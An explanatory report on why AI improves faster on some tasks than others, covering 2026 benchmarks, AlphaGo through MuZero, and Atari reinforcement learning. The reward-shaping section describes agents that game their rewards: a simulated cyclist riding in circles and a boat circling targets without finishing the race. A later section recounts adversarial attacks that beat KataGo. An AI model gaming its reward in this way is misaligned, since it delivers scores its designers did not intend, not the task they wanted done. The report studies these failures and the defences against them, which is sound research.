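# Why AI progress is faster on some tasks than on others, and what benchmark gains show

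## What makes a task easy for AI to learn, and why studied tasks are not a fair sample

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve much faster on some tasks than on others. They passed the best human players at the board game Go years ago, but they still do badly at some tasks that people find no harder and often much easier. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, and they track it mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. This report examines why the speeds differ and how much a benchmark gain shows about progress in AI as a whole.

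Results from the autumn of 2026 show how wide the gap can be. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, tested how well language models could steer a simulated humanoid through ten household and light industrial tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, came first, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. It never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano or adding a number on an abacus. Yet no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put five dishes in the rack.

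The models used the same robot for the piano and the laundry, and had five practice runs at each. Some of the difference may come from the robot's three-fingered hands, which probably suit pressing keys better than lifting plates. But tests with other robots show a similar pattern. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports results from eight real robot set-ups, where GPT-6 Astra did well at picking things off a table but struggled with flexible objects and tasks that need precise contact.

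### Three ways of learning

A large language model is first trained to predict text. A training program hides the next word, the model predicts it, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word a little more likely next time. After trillions of words, the model has learned a good deal about the subjects people write about. So this method needs a task that people have written a lot about, such as applying tax law. People have written much less about how hard to grip a wet plate, so a model learns less about it this way.

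In imitation, a model learns only from records of someone doing the task, which pair each situation with what the expert did. Imitation can work the same way as prediction. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, shows this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia made up a language of 17 symbols for the puzzle. The first sixteen symbols of a "sentence" give the starting board, each later one names the tile that moves, and a full stop marks the solved puzzle. Once the starting board is given, a model that predicts the next symbol is predicting the next move.

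To learn by imitation, an AI system needs a record of actions, not only results, since a photograph of a folded shirt doesn't show the movements that folded it. The recorded tasks also have to be similar to the one it is learning. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, access to demonstrations raised the model's success on four simulated humanoid tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%, but across the benchmarks the benefit shrank as tasks became less similar to the ones demonstrated. The model consulted the demonstrations as notes, without further training, but systems that train on demonstrations have much the same trouble. A system that only copies people is also unlikely to become better than they are.

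Trial and error, or reinforcement learning, has no such limit. The system makes an attempt, a program scores it, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. This requires a great many attempts that each use few resources, and a score that accurately measures success. Some early attempts must also succeed, because the system learns nothing if every attempt scores zero. Developers often combine the methods. AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, learned first from expert games and then by playing against itself. Language models now learn first by prediction and then by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check.

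### Five features of a task

From these needs one can read off the features that should make a task easy for current methods.

| Feature | Definition | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | A program that reproduces a task's rules or surroundings, so that a system can practise cheaply and often | Chess: a short program holds every rule | Calming a crying baby |
| Human performance data | Records of people doing the task, from which a system can learn by imitation | Translation: parliaments and publishers have long issued the same text in two languages | Folding laundry: millions of people do it and hardly anyone records the hand movements |
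| Short-term progress signal | Feedback during or soon after an attempt that shows whether it is going better or worse | Tuning a guitar: the player hears each turn of the peg | Planting an orchard: the first real harvest comes years later |
| Cheap verifier | An inexpensive procedure that checks whether an answer is right | A finished sudoku | Advice to a friend on whether to change careers |
| Little need for a broad world model | A world model is a system's internal knowledge of how its surroundings work, used to predict what will follow from an action; some tasks need only a small one | Putting a list of names in alphabetical order | Planning a wedding |

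Tasks often have some of these features without the others. A sudoku has a verifier but a poor progress signal, because a wrong digit can go unnoticed until the grid is nearly full. The features also help only when someone builds the training around them. The simulated laundry task had a simulator and a verifier (a program could tell whether every piece was in the drum), and still every model failed, but each had only five practice runs, which made little use of either.

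The harm done by errors may also belong on the list. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation between Cotra and Narayanan, discusses it alongside the ease of collecting data. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, used it to explain why AI tools that write research reports were then more useful than agents that shop, because a bad paragraph does less harm than a bad purchase. Simulators are valuable for training largely because they remove most of this harm. Easy retries help even after training. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that success on one simulated benchmark roughly tripled when the usual number of steps was multiplied by ten. Real robots could not easily be given so many extra steps, because of safety, wear and time.

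The need for a world model is the hardest of the five to define. Narayanan gave the example of playing rock-paper-scissors with a chatbot. He let the model go first, won every round, and asked why he was so good at the game. Its reply suggested that he could read robot minds. The model had the rules but lacked the context that players take turns in a chat, whereas in the real game they move at the same time. Narayanan reported that newer models already did somewhat better.

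Since then, models have become good at working out the rules of small worlds. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a benchmark of turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. The designers left out language, numbers and cultural symbols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand, and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomed this after years of arguing for symbolic world models. But he thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

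### Two statements from 2019

Two researchers had mentioned parts of this list in interviews with AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. In *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, said the field was good at building systems that far outdo people at one narrow task, provided that researchers can state exactly what they want. He gave AlphaGo and two video-game programs as examples, and added that such systems also failed in surprising ways. A precise objective makes a verifier possible, so this is an early version of the claim that AI improves first at tasks that can be checked.

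In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, said that nobody knew how to give computers a basic common-sense understanding of the world. He did not think deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, was aimed at this problem, and he expected a solution to take decades even after the field changed course. He said a system would impress him if it could answer every question in a set written to be easy for people and hard for computers.

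*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) is close to that test. It has 544 short questions of this kind, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% right on a single try. Human raters with pen and paper got 90.8% on the 136 original questions, from which the researchers made the rest. When a model had to be right on all of 16 tries, four at each of four variants of a question, the best score fell to 92.4%. There is no matching human figure, though four different people all gave the right answer on only 86 of the 136 original questions. Nearly three quarters of the models' wrong answers came from errors in visual perception.

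By this measure, deep learning has made most of the progress that Davis thought it would not make. The measure is narrow, since the typical question took people about a minute. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the newest models are still uneven, but no longer because of simple errors, which makes the unevenness harder to describe. In one example from the robot experiments, GPT-6 Astra carried on with its current step and left the refrigerator open. That looks a lot like missing common sense, even in a model that answers nearly all the quiz questions. The eight cases that follow, from Go to research judgement, test both Gleave's statement and Davis's.

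### Tractability and selection

If scores rise quickly on twenty benchmarks in a row, one explanation is that the tasks are tractable, meaning that they have features that suit the methods available at the time. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the strictest version of this explanation, arguing that reasoning models can automate any domain in which the underlying model has enough knowledge and training can use exact feedback about correctness.

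The other explanation is a selection effect, meaning that the twenty tasks are not a fair sample of all tasks. Researchers choose problems on which they expect to make progress, funders back problems that already show it, and a benchmark with no gains for three years gets little publicity. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from about 2023, makes this point about a popular chart that shows AI matching people at one task after another. The tasks on the chart, including handwriting recognition and reading comprehension, required no knowledge of a particular workplace and no long process of revision. The essay therefore treats them as one achievement repeated, like a tennis player winning four tournaments, which tells us little about how the player would do at cycling. Models have since advanced well beyond such short tasks (GPT-6 Astra has helped to solve long-standing open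 problems in mathematics), but the objection to counting milestones as if they were independent still holds.

Both explanations can be true of the same benchmark, because how easy a task is to learn often affects how much effort it gets. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that collecting knowledge and building verifiers is expensive, as it was for programming, and expects companies to pay for it first where they can assemble the data and make a profit. In programming, the task's features made fast progress possible, and the money then produced it. Conversely, Gleave called AI research "quite fashion driven" and thought some problems went neglected partly because no one had "a solid angle of attack" on them. When a task looks intractable, it draws little effort and progress is slow, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the slowness is due to the task itself.

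One way to investigate this is to compare different developers' models on the same tasks. On the 16-try measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 8 points lower on questions with pictures than on text-only questions, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 points lower. Both models faced the same questions, so the questions' features cannot explain the difference between the two drops. Something about how the companies built the models must explain it, although the models also differ in age. Lee reports a milder case in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On indices compiled by the research group Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra set the record in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

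Task selection can also make AI look weaker than it is. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a test panel got it wrong at least once, and the ARC Prize Foundation deliberately looks for tasks that people can do and machines cannot. Such benchmarks would also show steep gains later, partly because scores that start low have little room to fall. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* proposes choosing tasks for robot benchmarks based on what people need done, regardless of what robots can currently do. Those tasks would not be a random sample of all tasks either, but what researchers measure would depend less on what already works.

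### Level and rate

How well a system does a task is often confused with how fast it is improving. In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it, which lets the model carry forward its own notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its internal reasoning from one step to the next. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its successor had reached 100% with the second kind of software by December. Scores were therefore near zero in March even though progress over the following months was very fast. The two September scores came from the same model, so a measured level also depends on the software used with the model.

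Robots are a less extreme case. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that the robotics company XDOF ran 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, thirty times each. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded 19.6% of the time. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, which is about double the earlier rate but still poor for household work.

How large a gain looks depends on the scale used to measure it. A model at 98% can gain at most two points, so some analysts prefer odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In odds, the XDOF result is nearly a threefold rise. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a similar index, based on the odds that one robot-control system beats another, and reports a gain of more than ninefold in three months, against 2.4-fold in the twelve months before. Playground sells evaluations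 of robot models, and a ninefold rise sounds more dramatic than its other figure for the same three months, an increase from 25% to 43% in the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time.

General language models hold the first two places in that index, ahead of every system designed for robots. This bears on a 2025 disagreement between Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, and Narayanan. Cotra thought that training on games and code might carry over to fields where data are scarce, so that models would need far fewer examples of each task. Narayanan expected much of the learning to require real-world use. If Cotra is right, a task's own features will matter less as models improve. The robot results favour Cotra's view, but outsiders do not know how much robot data, if any, went into the models.

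On XDOF's robots, models failed all 143 valid attempts at spreading out a T-shirt before GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. A score of zero doesn't show how fast models are improving, so the zero on the washing machine task may end as quickly as the T-shirt one did, or it may last for years.

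## Go: a perfect simulator and a large record of expert games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The rules are short and a finished game has a clear winner. Yet the best Go programs still played at amateur level eighteen years after a computer beat the world chess champion.

### Chess and Go as tests of machine intelligence

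Board games are among the oldest tests of machine intelligence. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) notes that Babbage, Turing, Shannon and von Neumann all worked on computer chess, which then became the grand challenge for a generation of AI researchers. Games offer an exact score and human champions to compare with. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that they are also "a microcosm of something important in real life" that one can practise many times. Much the same properties make a task easy to train on, so researchers who used games as tests were choosing tractable tasks, whether or not they meant to.

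In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. It searched through vast numbers of possible move sequences and scored the resulting positions with a formula that experts had tuned by hand. The formula was useless outside chess. Go then became the hardest classic game left for computers to master.

Go was hard for computers partly because it has so many possible lines of play. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and a game lasts about 80 moves, which gives 35^80 possible lines, a number with 124 digits. For Go the figures are about 250 and 150, and 250^150 has 360 digits. Computers can't search every line of chess to the end either, so chess programs stop early and score the position they have reached. This works because counting the pieces gives a good indication of who is ahead. Go positions are harder to score because all stones are alike, and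 whether a group survives can depend on a stone at the far side of the board. Clark and Storkey (2014) noted in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* that nobody had found good rules of thumb for telling who was winning.

The best programs avoided the problem by playing a position out to the end many times with partly random moves and counting the wins, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) attributes most of the advance in computer Go after 2006 to better search of this kind. Programs reached strong amateur level, and then progress slowed. Forecasts that a win over a professional was at least a decade away made sense if only search was likely to improve. The forecasters seem to have missed convolutional networks, which had recently transformed image recognition and could process the board as a 19-by-19 image.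 In December 2014 Clark and Storkey still described human experts as "comfortably ahead", but ten months later AlphaGo beat a professional 5–0.

### How AlphaGo learned

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind built AlphaGo in stages. The team first trained a 13-layer network to imitate human players by predicting their next move, using about 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, the network's first choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. Small improvements in accuracy produced large improvements in playing strength.

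A copy of this network then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. A win counted as +1 and a loss as −1, and training made all the winner's moves a little more likely and all the loser's a little less likely. This rewards some bad moves, but over enough games those errors average out. The new network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without lookahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 simulations for every move. An earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11%.

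The team next trained a value network to estimate from a position who will win, an evaluation that Go programmers had lacked. When trained on the human games, the network memorised them, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share a result, so the 30 million positions held far fewer than 30 million independent examples. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016) puts the record at 160,000 games. This was too few to train the value network, so the team used the simulator to have the self-play network play 30 million new games, and took a single position from each. The error was then nearly the same on the training games (0.226) as on new ones (0.234).

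In a match, AlphaGo combined these networks in a tree search. Each simulation went down the tree of possible moves, choosing the move with the highest Q + u at every step. Q is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the move. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability that the imitation network gives the move and N is how often the search has tried it. The search therefore favored plausible moves at first, but their bonus shrank as it tried them more often. The program scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout to the end of the game. When its time ran out, it played the move it had visited most. The search worked better with suggestions from the imitation network than from the stronger self-play network, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

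AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs while running on a single machine. It also won 77% of its games against the commercial program Crazy Stone after giving it four free moves at the start. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017, according to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Lake and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo had in effect learned from at least 100 million games by the time it played Lee. A person who played ten games a day for eighty years would finish fewer than 300,000.

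### What made Go convenient

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy listed seven properties of Go that suited AlphaGo and that most real problems lack. Each property corresponds to particular steps in AlphaGo's training or search.

| Property | Where AlphaGo used it |
|---|---|
| Known rules, with no element of chance | Tree search: each move leads to exactly one next position |
| Full information | All the networks: the board shows everything that matters, with no hidden cards to guess |
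| A discrete set of moves | Imitation and search: the network gives a probability to each point on the board, and the tree has one branch per move |
| A perfect simulator | Self-play, the 30 million games for the value network, and the search |
| Short games | Self-play: one result has to serve as feedback for a couple of hundred moves, not many thousands |
| Clear scoring | Self-play and the value network: every finished game has a certain winner |
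| Many human games | The imitation network |

Go has four of the five features that should make a task easy to learn. It lacks a short-term progress signal, because the rules give no points until the game ends. AlphaGo learned its own signal by training a value network on the results of millions of games to estimate the outcome after each move. This was feasible because even games between weak players end with a winner. In some video games, a beginner almost never scores, so the same method would have little to learn from.

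Karpathy's properties cannot explain the timing of progress in Go, because the game's rules, scoring and suitability for simulation were the same in 1997 as in 2015. These properties made Go tractable only once large neural networks, and the computers to train them, were available.

### Taking the conveniences away

DeepMind's later programs worked without some of these properties, which makes them useful as experiments on which ones mattered.

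AlphaGo Zero used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains that the program began with random moves and learned from its own search. Guided by the current network, the search usually found a better move than the network chose alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner, and the improved network made the next search stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

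That score overstates the case against human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Two design changes each added about 600 points on the Elo rating scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. For a fairer comparison, the team trained a network of the same design only on human games. It predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did and was stronger at first, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. A third program, AlphaGo Master, combined the new method with human games and some hand-designed inputs. It lost 89–11 to a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for longer. Human games therefore sped up early progress but weren't necessary for strong play. They may still have mattered historically, since DeepMind used imitation to build its first strong program.

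This worked in large part because the search supplied a better move to copy at every turn, whereas plain trial and error supplies only one result per game. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, a 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Eric Jang compares AlphaGo with language models, for which the simplest kind of reinforcement learning has to determine which of more than 100,000 word fragments deserve credit for a result.

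AlphaZero, the next program, tested how much this success depended on Go in particular. Go suits convolutional networks unusually well because a local pattern means much the same wherever it appears, and rotating and reflecting a position gives eight training examples. Chess suits them less well, since pawns move only forward and a queen can cross the board in one move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues dropped the tricks based on symmetry and applied the same algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. AlphaZero passed the level of Stockfish, the champion chess program, after four hours of training, although those hours used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate games. In 100 games against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, so the method evidently did not need Go's symmetries, though they had helped.

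All these programs still had the rules built into their search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) list three uses of the rules in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*: working out the position after each move, excluding illegal moves, and recognising the end of a game. Their program MuZero replaced all three with a learned model. One network turns the board into an internal state, a second predicts how that state will change after a move, and a third uses the state to estimate the best next move and the likely winner. The internal state need not resemble a Go board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a record across 57 Atari games.

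MuZero could plan without being given the rules, but it still needed a simulator to learn them. It trained by playing enormous numbers of games in the real environment, which supplied the legal moves at each actual turn and the result. Its search used the learned model instead of the simulator, and that model was better in some games than in others. In Go, longer searches kept improving play even at about a hundred times the length used in training, while in Atari the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations per move.

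MuZero also still relied on full information, since its method does not directly handle games such as poker. Other programs do without it. *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond* (2020) reports that self-play had reached the level of the best human players in poker and in the cooperative card game Hanabi. All of these programs could still easily play millions of games, each ending in a definite result.

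### The attacks on KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a program can still have gaps in its knowledge after unlimited practice in a perfect simulator. The program was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. The researchers trained an attacking program whose only goal was to beat a frozen copy of KataGo.

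The first attack made KataGo pass too early, under a scoring rule made for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and a simple patch stopped it completely. In the second, the attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. When KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, far more than it needs to beat any human, the attacker won 97% of games. At ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

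The attacker plays Go so badly that it loses to amateurs. A human can also use its trick without a computer's precision. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the game records and then won more than 90% of games, unaided, against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

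KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original attack soon stopped working, but after further training the attacker could beat KataGo again, winning 47% of games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others. In one, attacker and defender took turns improving for nine rounds. The other was a Go program built on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from convolutional networks.

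| Defence | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | New trick involving a needless gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with more positions added (May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
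| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped: each program that had practised against an attack defended well against that version, and the newly trained attacker in the third row won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. Human players find the variants of the ring similar and about equally easy to stop, while the programs had to learn them almost one at a time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only meets opponents that play as it does may never see the positions that would expose its mistake.

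The attackers had an arguably unfair advantage, since they could play thousands of games against KataGo while it was unable to learn from them, and no human champion has to play under that restriction. That explains how the researchers found the weakness more than why it exists. The result also shows a limit of ratings as a measure of skill. An Elo rating ranks all players on a single scale, but here the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. KataGo's rating accurately summarized its games against opponents who were trying to play good Go, but it did not reveal this weakness.

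### What carried over to other tasks

AlphaGo's skill at Go carried over to almost no other task. Lake and colleagues pointed out that human players can adapt to countless variants of Go, which AlphaGo could not represent. Even AlphaZero, which was more general, needed a separately trained copy for each of its three games. The win over Lee Sedol therefore did not show that machines could reason about strategy in general.

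The method did much better. Gary Marcus objected in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that what held for Go might not hold for many other problems, and that DeepMind had reported no results outside games of perfect information, not even on Atari. MuZero's Atari record answered the second objection within two years. Later systems that write mathematical proofs also combined search with learned evaluation. Hassabis (2026) says in *From games to biology and beyond* that the breakthrough still informs DeepMind's work towards general AI. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but these later programs did build on it.

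Planning is harder when nobody can compute the next state exactly. A roboticist's essay, *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018), gives the example of a robot looking for the way out of a building. Programs could predict only a few frames of future video, and the essay considers it hopeless to search over every possible picture hundreds of frames ahead. It recommends planning over abstract events instead, such as what kind of room lies behind a door. MuZero's internal state was a step in that direction, but MuZero could be wrong about the next position millions of times while it learned without serious consequences.

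## Video games: what happens when feedback comes late

A beginner at some video games can play for days without scoring a point, whereas every game of Go has a winner. Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, allow a fairly controlled comparison. Researchers can run the same learning program on dozens of them in the same simulator and compare its performance when points come quickly and when they come late.

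*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) repeats an early argument for testing AI on Atari games, which is that they are free of experimenters' bias because outsiders created them. That doesn't make them a fair sample of tasks. A commercial game has to keep a new player interested, which is probably why most of them award points within seconds.

### One program, 49 games

In 2015 DeepMind reported in *Nature* how its Deep Q-Network (DQN) performed on 49 Atari games. It trained a separate copy from scratch on each game, with the same design and settings. DQN received only the screen image, the score and the list of possible actions. Every four frames it chose one of up to 18 actions, which are the joystick positions with and without the fire button.

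For each action a, the network estimates Q(s, a), the points that will follow if the player takes that action in situation s. After each choice, training moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the points just received, s′ is the new situation, and the last term is the network's estimate for the best action available there. The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later points count for less. Information about a reward therefore spreads backwards, from the action that earned it to the actions that led there. If no points ever arrive, there is nothing to spread.

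After about 38 days' worth of play on each game, DQN reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of the 49 games. At Breakout, where the player earns points for each brick broken with a bouncing ball, it scored about 13 times as much as the tester. On Montezuma's Revenge it scored zero. Gorila, a version of DQN spread over many computers, averaged 4.2 points there, according to *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017), while an average human gets 4,753.

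Later accounts sometimes omit these failures. Both *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2019) and *Learning to Play* (2026) say that DQN reached human-level play on 49 games, but that is the total number it was tested on.

DQN also did badly at some games that give points quickly. It managed about 13% of the tester's score at Ms. Pac-Man, which gives points for nearly every dot the player eats, and about 7% at Asteroids. These games differ in more than the timing of their points, so a cleaner test would keep the game the same and change only the feedback. That is roughly what researchers later did with Montezuma's Revenge.

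### The arithmetic of late feedback

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through a maze of rooms. The player earns the first points by picking up a key. To reach it, the explorer has to climb down ladders, catch a rope and jump over a rolling skull, and most mistakes are fatal.

Suppose a reward requires ten correct choices in a row, with one correct action out of 18 each time. A player who chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/18)^10, or about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. At DQN's pace of 15 choices a second, that would take around 75,000 years. Now suppose the game rewards each correct choice and lets the same player continue from there. Each of the same ten choices then takes 18 tries on average, so all ten take about 180 tries, or 12 seconds of play.

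The real game is easier than this in one respect, because several actions often work equally well. But it is also much longer. Badia and colleagues note that games of this kind may require hundreds of actions before the first reward. If half of the available actions were acceptable at each of 100 steps, random play would still succeed only about once in 10^30 attempts.

People don't explore at random. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) points out that even a first-time player responds to what is on the screen and uses common sense. Someone who has seen ladders and keys before will try to climb the ladders and collect the keys. That knowledge provides much of the guidance that frequent points would otherwise give, so how much a learner needs quick feedback on a task depends partly on what the learner already knows.

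### Reward shaping

The most direct remedy is to add rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, but this can easily go wrong. In one experiment from the 1990s, a simulated cyclist received a reward for moving towards a goal but no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on one half of each lap. OpenAI described a similar failure in 2016 with the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing and catching fire. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

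In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add rewards without creating such loopholes. The programmer first assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says how promising it looks. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ close to 1, a move to a better situation earns about as much as the move back costs, so a cyclist going round in circles gains nothing. More generally, add up the extra rewards over a whole game, discounting each for its delay:

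[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, as does every later term except the last. If the potential is zero when the game ends, the added rewards sum to −Φ(s₀). This sum depends only on where the game started, so it changes every strategy's total reward by the same amount and doesn't affect which strategy is best.

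The theorem doesn't cover how quickly a program will find that strategy. If Φ measured straight-line closeness to the key, the program would lose reward whenever the route led away from the key, as it does in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) call such rewards deceptive in *First return, then explore*. Their example is a household robot that heads straight for a coffee machine and ends up in a dead end. To design a good Φ, someone must already know roughly how to do the task.

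### Programs that produce their own signals

Other researchers tried to do without that knowledge by rewarding novelty. A curiosity bonus gives the program extra reward for reaching screens unlike those it has seen before, even if the game awards no points for them. Early versions estimated how often the program had seen similar screens and gave larger bonuses for rarer ones. *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* calls the results on Montezuma's Revenge impressive. By 2020 the best average score on that game under the usual test rules was 11,618, more than twice the human average. At that point no program had scored a point under those rules on Pitfall, another game with very late rewards.

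Curiosity can also get in the way. Never Give Up, a DeepMind program with two kinds of novelty bonus, did well on several games that need exploration. But at Surround it played about as badly as a random player, while the program it was built on, R2D2, got the best possible score. DeepMind's Agent57 therefore adjusts how curious it is. It maximises

points + β × novelty

and learns 32 strategies, each with its own β and its own discount γ. A separate controller tracks which of them have recently scored well and uses those more often.

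The discount matters for games such as Skiing, where the player must pass through a series of gates. Each missed gate adds five seconds, but the game reports the total only at the end. A reward 1,000 choices away keeps less than 0.01% of its value with γ = 0.99, and about 90% with γ = 0.9999, the highest setting in Agent57.

Agent57 was the first program of its type to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set. MuZero, which can plan without being given a game's rules, had beaten it on 51 games and R2D2 on 52. On the remaining games, these two programs often learned nothing, even though they scored more than ten times the human benchmark elsewhere. The last games on which programs beat the benchmark were mainly those with late rewards, which is fairly good evidence that late feedback was a large part of the difficulty. Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames of practice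 per game, or about 42 years of continuous play. DeepMind's *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presents a successor that needed about 390 million frames, or 75 days.

Ecoffet and colleagues developed Go-Explore, largely at Uber's AI laboratory, because they thought curious programs failed by forgetting how to get back to promising places, or by dying on the way there while trying new things. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, treating similar-looking screens as one. It picks a situation, returns to it, takes up to 100 mostly random actions, and adds anything new to the archive. Because the program keeps its progress and continues from there, much as in the second case in the arithmetic above, simple random actions are enough.

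The main version of Go-Explore returns to a place it reached earlier by restoring a saved state of the simulator, which is instant and never fails. A second stage practises from points along the best routes to learn a strategy that can cope with small disturbances. Under the usual test rules, the simulator sometimes repeats the previous action, so a memorised sequence of button presses soon goes wrong. Another version doesn't restore saved states and learns to find its way back.

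| Method | Extra signal | Restores saved simulator states? | Average score on Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | None | No | 0 |
| Best earlier result under the usual rules | Novelty | No | 11,618 |
| Agent57 | Novelty, with adjustable curiosity | No | Above the human 4,753, under easier rules |
| Go-Explore, using screen images only | Archive of places reached | Yes | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, also told the room, position, level and keys | Archive of places reached | Yes | 1,731,645 |
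| Go-Explore with a learned way back, told the same facts | Archive of places reached | No | 97,728 |

The human world record is 1.2 million. Much of Go-Explore's best score evidently came from the added facts about the game, which raised the score about fortyfold. Restoring saved states also helped a lot, though the version that didn't restore them still scored eight times the earlier best.

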